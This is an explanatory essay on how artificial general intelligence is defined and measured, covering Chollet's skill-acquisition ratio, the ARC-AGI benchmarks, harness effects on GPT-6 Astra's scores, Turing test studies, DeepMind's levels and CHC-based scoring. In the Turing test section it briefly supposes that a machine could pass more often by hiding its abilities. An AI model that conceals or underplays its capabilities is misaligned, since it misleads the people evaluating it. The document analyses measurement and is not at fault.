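Pei Wang, the designer of NARS, defined intelligence differently in 1995, as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". NARS is built on this assumption of insufficiency, which also means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and may be unlike anything the system has met. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence, but it would not count as intelligent on Wang's definition because it has unlimited computing power.

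Legg and Hutter think the condition about resources is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, there is no need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we would not rate a rat with human-level abilities above a human just because its brain was smaller.

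The rat example shows that we don't normally judge a system more intelligent for using fewer resources. But Wang included his condition for another reason, to distinguish a system that works out what to do when it lacks the answer from one that carries out a complete procedure, as a calculator does when it multiplies. His definition captures that difference, but it doesn't provide a score, and it can be hard to tell from outside which kind of system something is.

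Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) turns the emphasis on learning into a measure. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains at new tasks for the prior knowledge and experience it needs. His full formula is long, but its core is a ratio averaged over a range of tasks:

intelligence = average of [(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)]

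Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Priors are anything useful for the task that the system had at the start, including knowledge its programmers built in. Experience is the useful information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that the training does not reveal, so the system has to work it out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.8 at a card game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. One needs experience of 0.1 and the other needs 0.7. Although both play equally well, the quick learner scores (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.1) = 2, which is four times the slow learner's score of (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5.

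This is why Chollet denies that skill alone shows intelligence. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) explains his view that AI developers have often been "buying skill" with huge amounts of data and computing power. Given enough examples of a task, a system can succeed on new cases by filling in the gaps between old ones. That skill may be very useful, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for.

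The philosopher Ned Block's imaginary look-up table, which holds a sensible reply to every possible conversation, shows how Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter. Legg and Hutter's definition does not depend on how an agent works inside, so the table would be highly intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments. Chollet's formula gives it a score of zero, because it already has every answer and so its generalisation difficulty is zero. Ng sides with Legg and Hutter. He argues that a language model that can no longer learn may still be intelligent at the tasks it does, and he treats the speed of learning as a separate quality. Present ability may matter more to someone who wants to use a machine, but anyone predicting how it will handle work that does not exist yet should consider how it learns.

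Chollet also differs from Legg and Hutter in using humans as the standard. He distinguishes local generalisation (handling new cases of a familiar task) from broad generalisation (coping with situations the designer did not foresee). He calls the level beyond both "extreme generalisation", which *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) quotes as "adaptation to unknown unknowns across an unknown range of tasks and domains". He regards human intelligence as general only over the range of tasks people can face, and he thinks a fair comparison must give the machine roughly the same starting knowledge as a person.

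Chollet's formula also can't be calculated exactly, because it measures priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute exactly. These lengths, too, depend on the choice of reference machine. He therefore offered a set of puzzles designed to hold some of these quantities roughly fixed.

### The ARC-AGI tests

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles made of small grids of coloured squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill in the hole in a closed shape. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* reports that there are 900 puzzles, all made by hand.

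The design tries to control each part of Chollet's ratio. Every task has its own rule, and the tasks used for official scores are not public, which keeps generalisation difficulty high. The example pairs are the only experience the solver gets within a task. Solvers don't need to know a language or any facts. The priors are what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which they believe people have from birth or early infancy. It includes counting, simple geometry, and the ideas that the world contains separate objects and that some things pursue goals.

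*H-ARC* (2024), by Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University, found that human participants solved about 64 per cent of the public evaluation tasks on average. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the hidden tasks, and for several years language models did worse. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power.

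Contests with strict limits on computing gave lower scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best entry in 2024 reached 55.5 per cent. It also describes a network that scored 45 per cent with only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with many billions in large language models. A network that small is far from generally intelligent, so a respectable score on these puzzles is not enough to show generality.

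ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its tasks still use grids, but they combine several rules or make one rule depend on the context, so it is harder to succeed by trying out many simple rules. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, kept only tasks that at least two human testers had solved within two attempts. Leading models scored below 5 per cent at launch. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, and the winner scored 24.03 per cent.

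These barriers did not last long. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that completes a grid correctly has acquired the rule and could use it again in closely related problems. A correct grid does not establish that. The puzzles also do not test whether a system keeps what it has learned, since each task starts afresh.

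ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets no instructions or stated goal, and must explore by acting, build a model of how the game works, decide what would count as winning, and plan how to get there. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and the games let it compare how much interaction people and machines need to succeed.

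The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring rule that applied at launch. The score for each level is the human number of actions divided by the machine's number, squared, up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the machine gets (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. A machine can work through any number of possibilities between actions without affecting its score.

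People solved all 135 environments, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100 per cent, because the human standard at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players in each environment. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. ARC Prize's account of its September results uses an easier standard, the median number of actions among the people who completed a level.

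| Version | What the solver must do | Human result | Early AI result | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from example grids | About 64% on average (public evaluation tasks) | About 20% (2020 contest) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Infer combined or context-dependent rules | At least two people solved every task | Below 5% | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) |
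| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Discover the rules and goal of a game | People solved every environment | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast. The best model at launch scored 0.37 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test.

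A language model playing a game receives a description of the screen, reasons privately, and returns an action. It remembers only what the harness passes back to it for the next move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every step, using only a record of its recent moves with brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest parts disappeared.

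OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarises old material before space runs out. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two arrangements on games that are not fully public. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward any notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's private reasoning and uses compaction.

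| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra's reasoning effort made almost no difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in this harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. So Astra could evidently work out the games, and its main problem in the Standard harness was losing track of what it had already worked out. The better run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

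ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to succeed in the Standard harness, which gives it all the information it needs and leaves it to decide what to write down. Keeping good notes is a useful ability, and Astra's 62.7 per cent is a fair measure of how well it plays when it has to rely on them. The Standard harness is also the right choice for comparing companies, because it is common to all of them. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 99.9 per cent, which news outlets widely compared with Sol's 7.8 per cent from the Standard harness. That comparison mixes an improvement in the model with a change in its memory.

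The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, though, because human testers did not have their thoughts erased after each move. With this harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels. Even the Standard harness is software that somebody designed, so every score reflects both the model and its harness, and people who use Astra also use the whole system.

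Not every harness is acceptable, however. When researchers at Duke University and ARC Prize gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness made by hand for a game they already knew, it scored 97.1 per cent. With the same harness, it scored zero on an unfamiliar game, because the people who built the harness had done the learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after OpenAI published its results, Chollet ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. He accepted general settings that were available to every customer and not developed for the test, as long as the testers report the settings and the cost. This rule is sensible, and under it the score of 99.9 per cent is legitimate for Astra as a system.

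With either harness, the action count covers only the experience a system gains during the game, while Chollet's ratio also includes relevant knowledge from before it. Training a model on thousands of similar games reduces the actions it needs and so raises its score, even though its total experience is enormous. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but The Decoder notes that his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

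Astra also came out after the format was public, so its near-perfect score shows that it can learn new games of this kind very efficiently. No one outside OpenAI knows how much prior experience it took to reach that efficiency. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

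In the 2026 paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv keep Chollet's interest in learning but drop the word "general". They argue that human intelligence is not general and only seems so because we cannot see our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, yet ordinary computers play far better. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just less bad than other people.

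Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general because it could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. The four authors reply that real people have limited amounts of all three and can do only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. Both claims can be true, but Hassabis and Musk describe what an idealised brain could eventually do, which doesn't help much in measuring an actual person or machine.

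The authors propose aiming for superhuman adaptable intelligence instead. A system with this kind of intelligence could learn to outperform people at any important task people can do, and could also take on useful tasks people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to a new task. They expect specialised systems to win because energy and computing power are finite, and effort devoted to one task is not available for another.

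They use the same point to reject universal intelligence as unachievable, saying that no finite machine could perform strongly across all computable environments. But Legg and Hutter's measure does not require strong performance in all of them. It gives every agent a score, and one finite machine can score higher than another.

Speed of adaptation is easier to measure than success at every possible task, and a system that learns fast remains useful when the work changes. The authors recommend giving a system a great deal of general knowledge about the world beforehand so that it can pick up new tasks quickly, but Chollet's ratio counts that knowledge against it. An employer has good reason to ignore this penalty, because a recruit who learns fast thanks to a good education is still a fast learner, but someone studying intelligence needs it to separate learning ability from preparation.

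Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine, which determined how much each environment counted. Goldfeder and his colleagues' definition requires a similar choice, because someone must decide which tasks are "important," and they give no rule for doing so.

Their case for specialisation also looks weaker when one system can make its own specialised tools. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols' movements. Each program was useful only for that game, but Astra could write different ones for the next game.

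## How is AI measured against human mental abilities?

Someone has to choose the tasks in any test of general intelligence. Ability-based definitions base this choice on human psychology. The oldest proposals relied on a single test. Later ones grade a machine on many abilities, so someone must also decide how to combine the grades.

### The Turing test and the coffee test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden contestants. In Turing's first version, a man pretends to be a woman, while a woman tries to help the interrogator tell them apart. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most modern versions of the Turing test omit this comparison and test only whether people can tell the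 machine from the human.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 Turing test games. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was human. Someone guessing at random would mistake the AI for the human half the time.

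| System | Chosen as the human, with a persona | Chosen as the human, without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | Not tested | 23% |

When GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators judged it to be human more often than they did the real people. This persona doubled the model's success rate without giving it any new mental ability. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some decided that a witness was human because it didn't know something, so a machine may do better in this test by hiding its abilities.

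Researchers still dispute whether any machine has passed under Turing's own rules. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed his instructions more closely and set no time limit. Only one of their 37 interrogators mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human, and the researchers suggest that short games explain the earlier successes. But GPT-4-Turbo is an older model than GPT-4.5. They also describe a later 15-minute version of Jones and Bergen's experiment, in which interrogators correctly identified GPT-5 with a persona in only 41 per cent of games. The five-minute limit therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

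A Finnish experiment supports the same conclusion. Its designers expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, but *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The judges may have been somewhat better than chance, but 36 games are too few to tell.

These experiments are good evidence that some language models can pass for a person in conversation. Jones and Bergen say the test measures whether a machine can stand in for someone without the other party noticing. This ability matters for fraud and for some jobs, but the test leaves out most of what people can do.

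Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a more practical test, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, recognise the equipment and work out how to use it. But a company could build a robot that passes this test and is useless outside kitchens, and a person who cannot use their hands would fail it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included a similar task, cooking in any kitchen, in a set of five. The other four were to understand a film, understand a novel, write a bug-free 10,000-line program, and convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues think that failing some of these may show that a system is not AGI, but they doubt that passing all five would be enough. Developers who know a short list of tasks can build for it, so the list is more useful for ruling out generality than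 for establishing it.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, compared nine existing definitions before drawing up the Levels of AGI. They concluded that a useful definition should follow six principles.

1. It should concern what a system can do and not how it does it. An AGI need not be conscious or think as people do.
2. It should count both the range of tasks and the quality of the work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do so many things. Morris and her colleagues reply that a model that often gets its mathematics wrong is not good enough at it, however wide its range.
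3. It should require mental tasks but not physical ones. The mental tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
4. It should require only a demonstration of ability. If AGI had to be in wide use, a legal ban could prevent a machine from qualifying without changing what it could do.
5. Its tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score automatically.
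6. It should describe stages on the way to AGI as well as a destination.

The resulting grid has six rows for performance and two columns for range. The examples are the ones that its designers chose in 2023.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
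| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso, later renamed "exceptional" | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, the protein-structure program AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach that level on most mental tasks, though it may do better on some, as ChatGPT did at short essays.

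The grid helps explain some disagreements about whether AGI exists. Its designers put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at level 1, Legg's own (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do) at level 2, and OpenAI's at level 4.

However, nobody can yet use the grid to give a system a definite grade. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks make up the general column or what share of them a system must pass. They propose a "living benchmark", a collection of tests that people keep adding to. They write that a system falls short of a level if testers can find tasks that people can typically do but it cannot, yet they also write that passing a very high share of the tasks, probably less than all of them, should be enough. A system that passed 97 per cent would fail by the first standard but meet the second.

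*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the grid for making generality explicit, but observes that the choice of tests, the certification of results and any future revision remain tied to the institution that wrote it, Google DeepMind. The company also builds some of the systems that the grid is meant to grade.

### Is generality a matter of degree?

The Levels of AGI framework divides AI performance into five levels but generality into only two categories, narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that generality also comes in degrees, and they propose five levels of it above zero.

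| Level | Range | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A family of related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that call for different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most domains of human mental work | None |
| G.5 | All of them | None |

The objection is sound. A self-driving car has to plan a route, avoid obstacles and follow traffic rules, so it is less narrow than AlphaGo, but both have to go in the same column of the DeepMind grid. The grid also can't show that a language model has become broader unless the model's performance rises as well.

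But these levels leave out most of what the DeepMind grid gets right, because "operating successfully" in a domain isn't tied to a percentile. A system that was mediocre at everything might reach G.4 before one that was excellent at a third of human mental work. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a level even though Claude was far more capable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record that difference on separate scales for autonomy, effect on the environment and the complexity of goals. It would be better to fix a percentile and count the domains in which a system reaches it, which requires a list of domains.

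### Ten faculties and a human sample

Google DeepMind published such a list in March 2026. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking)
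- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Burnell and his colleagues want testers to give the same tasks to AI systems and to a large sample of people, under the same conditions. The tasks should be private, so that no system has trained on them, and an independent body should check the results. Testers then work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each of the ten faculties, without adding the results together. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary work.

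This standard compares AI with a sample representing adults who have finished secondary school, whether or not they have a given skill, whereas Levels of AGI uses adults who have the skill. A system that translates French better than 80 per cent of the sample could still be worse than the median French speaker, because most of the sample may know little French. The new standard describes a typical adult better but is less useful for judging the quality of a system's work.

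The framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* is so far only a plan. Its three profiles describe hypothetical systems, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. Google announced the paper with a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to get outside researchers to build such tests.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll definition

Hendrycks and colleagues scored real AI systems in October 2025. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests and is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

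CHC theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method. Psychologists give many mental tests to a large number of people and look for scores that rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, but their vocabulary is a poorer guide to how fast they can find a symbol on a page. Psychologists treat a cluster of related scores as evidence of one underlying ability. The theory places more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, far fewer broad abilities above them, and general intelligence at the top.

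*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how this became a test for machines. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, had listed 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and his colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and formed their ten abilities from the rest. Each is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean a system matches a well-educated adult.

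| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Testers divide each ability's 10 points among narrower ones. Reasoning, for example, includes two points for understanding what other people know. One question describes a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and asks whether a shopper who picks it up is likely to realise this. Another point is for working out a card-sorting rule from only "right" or "wrong" feedback. GPT-5 earned both points for understanding what other people know, but failed the card task and earned two of the four points for finding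 general rules from examples.

To test memory storage, a tester might show a system a film and ask about the plot a week later. Retrieval tests cover information already stored in a model, and both models scored zero out of four points for avoiding made-up answers.

The definition specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can replace a question once it becomes too familiar. Because people may grade the answers by hand, two careful graders could arrive at different totals. Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-5, so its score of 57 per cent describes AI in 2025, not how close AI is to AGI now.

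The two frameworks also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and his colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as keeping a whole project in a model's working memory to make up for its lack of long-term memory. Burnell and his colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools. They accept that a model's measured intelligence depends on its harness, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A model with a good note-taking system could therefore do well on memory under DeepMind's framework and badly under the CHC definition.

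### What does an average hide?

Suppose System M scores 100 out of 100 on nine of the ten abilities and zero on long-term memory storage, while System N scores 80 on all ten. The CHC definition uses the arithmetic mean, so System M's overall score is (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90 and System N's is 80. System M ranks higher even though it cannot store long-term memories.

Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that an arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero if any score is zero.

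Both are special cases of one formula:

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. If *p* is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. If *p* is 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. System M's square roots are nine 10s and a zero, which average 9, so its score is 81. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and when *p* is very negative, only the weakest ability matters. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

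| Measure | System M | System N |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90 | 80 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 80 |
| Weakest ability | 0 | 80 |
| Fourati's average over *p* | About 36 | 80 |

GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24 on Fourati's measure. He points out that GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 results of 10 to 18 per cent are closer to 24 than to its ordinary average. This is weak support for the measure, because the two percentages count different things and there is no reason they should match.

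His main argument is better. "General" refers to the range of a system's abilities, and System M has a gap that would spoil most long projects. A measure that penalizes a system for its weakest ability therefore fits the word better than the arithmetic mean does, and it correctly ranks System N first.

Even so, the geometric mean is not a good measure of progress. It gives System M the same score as a machine that can do nothing, although a person with severe amnesia can still reason, speak and do arithmetic. It also jumps when a score rises from zero. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 out of 100, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54, while its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60. To stop a single zero from making the whole score zero, Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, but the size of that number affects the result. System M's geometric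 mean is 25 if a zero counts as a millionth of full marks, and 50 if it counts as a thousandth.

The choice of average does not affect whether a system counts as AGI, though. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve that name for a score of 100, and an arithmetic mean can reach 100 only if every ability does. The arithmetic mean is misleading when people read a score of 57 per cent as "more than halfway to AGI".

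### Do human tests work on machines?

In people, mental abilities tend to go together. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits backwards probably has a good working memory for other things too, so a short test can predict a wide range of behaviour. A machine's abilities may not go together in this way. A program needs only a few lines of code to reverse a list of any length, whether or not it can follow an argument. Morris and colleagues therefore warn that researchers must check whether psychological tests are suitable for computers before relying on them.

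Hendrycks and his colleagues reply that they test many narrow abilities directly instead of inferring them from a few. They also treat success on any particular set of questions as necessary but usually not sufficient. This answers much of the objection, since a machine that summarises a story correctly has summarised it, however it did so. But it doesn't justify conclusions about untested abilities, and some tests still measure something different in a machine than in a person. A psychologist may learn something about a person's brain from a slow reaction time, but an AI system may respond slowly because of its network connection. This is one reason why *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* leaves speed out of its ten faculties and measures it separately.

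Another problem is that a model may have seen the test, or something very like it, in its training data. Hendrycks and his colleagues accuse some companies of raising their scores in this way, and they advise testers to reword questions or write similar new ones. DeepMind proposes keeping the tests private and having outsiders audit them. Rewording exposes a model that has memorised answers, and private tests make memorising harder. Neither method stops a company from training on many tasks of the same type, which is also a concern with ARC-AGI-3. The best protection is to include types of task that the developer did not expect.

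The equal weights are the hardest choice to defend. Hendrycks and his colleagues say they weighted the abilities equally to favour breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement. A system with perfect mental abilities and no body would score 100 per cent under the first scheme and 50 per cent under the second.

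Even with equal weights, the score depends on how abilities are divided. McGrew's list treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability, while the AGI score counts them as two. If we merged them and gave the resulting nine abilities equal weight, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 61. The change would be much greater for the geometric mean, which falls sharply when any one ability is weak. System M would have half marks for long-term memory instead of a zero, so its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 93.

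Both groups recommend publishing the full profile, which avoids the problem of how to weight the abilities and shows users which work not to give the system. Someone still has to choose which abilities to list, though. A system could score perfectly on all ten CHC abilities and still be unable to do a job that depends on touch.

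## Can AGI be defined by the work it does?

Under a work-based definition, a machine is AGI if it can do the work employers pay people to do, regardless of which mental abilities it uses. This avoids disputes about psychology, but someone still has to decide which work counts and how to add it up.

### From the employment test to OpenAI's Charter

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, who had long complained about AI programs with narrow expertise, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his rule that AI programs must be "able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The share of jobs that machines could do would measure progress, whereas the Turing test gives only a pass or a fail. Nilsson's lecture slides list some of these jobs, including financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so he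 clearly meant physical work to count.

*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares Nilsson's employment test with other practical tests. One is Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, attends classes as a human student would and earns a degree. MIRI considers Nilsson's test more demanding, which seems right because a degree covers one subject at a student's level, while the employment test covers everything from accounting to roofing.

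OpenAI's April 2018 Charter adopted a similar idea, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson only required machines to do the jobs, while OpenAI requires them to do the jobs better than people and without much supervision. OpenAI also uses a single threshold, "most", where Nilsson used a sliding scale.

The Charter is still on OpenAI's website. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but doesn't define AGI. A loose definition does little harm in a statement of purpose, but it is more troublesome when something depends on it, such as OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft or the Charter's promise to assist a rival that gets close to AGI first.

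### What is "most economically valuable work"?

Sarma and colleagues note that the Charter leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Suppose a town has 100 workers who all work the same hours, and a machine can do three of the town's five occupations better than they can.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Can the machine do the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 10 | $100 | Yes |
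| Accountant | 10 | $60 | Yes |
| Office clerk | 10 | $30 | Yes |
| Builder | 30 | $25 | No |
| Care worker | 40 | $20 | No |

The machine can do 60 per cent of the occupations but only 30 per cent of the hours. The workers earn $3,450 an hour between them, and the jobs the machine can do account for $1,900 of that, or 55 per cent. It therefore does "most" of the work if we count occupations or wages, but not if we count hours. OpenAI's use of the word "valuable" suggests it had something like wages in mind, but it didn't specify this in the Charter.

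Counting tasks could give yet another answer. A machine that could do 90 per cent of the tasks in each of the five occupations still couldn't do any of the jobs in full. An accountant who can hand over everything except meetings with clients still has a job, though the firm may need fewer accountants.

The Charter does not exclude physical work, and building and care are plainly valuable. But "most" does not mean all, so a machine with no body could qualify if desk work made up more than half of the total. In the town, desk work makes up more than half when measured by wages, but not when measured by hours.

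Automation also changes which work is valuable. Suppose the town's developers, accountants and clerks lose their jobs and become care workers. The machine can do everything it could before, but none of the work people are now paid for. If the Charter means the work people are paid for at the time, a machine could qualify as AGI one year and stop qualifying later without getting any worse.

One solution is to fix the date, as Karnofsky did when he tied his second definition of transformative AI to the jobs of 2016. But machines could outperform people at most of the work on a fixed list without being generally intelligent. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and modern farm machinery outperforms them at most of what they did. The Charter's requirement of high autonomy excludes a combine harvester with a driver, but it would not obviously exclude a fleet of self-driving ones.

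A bigger gap in the Charter's definition is that it refers to "systems" in the plural and doesn't require any one of them to do more than one job. A thousand narrow programs, each better than people at a single occupation, could together satisfy it. Nilsson's test has the same gap because it refers to "programs", also in the plural. The gap hardly matters for predicting wages, but the term AGI was meant to distinguish general systems from narrow ones, and the Charter's definition, read literally, doesn't do that.

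### Every task or every job?

Surveys of AI researchers show how much the wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts, a research group that has run versions of the survey since 2016, collaborated on it.

One group of 1,714 researchers was asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used the same term in an earlier survey for the much easier standard of typical human performance in most jobs.

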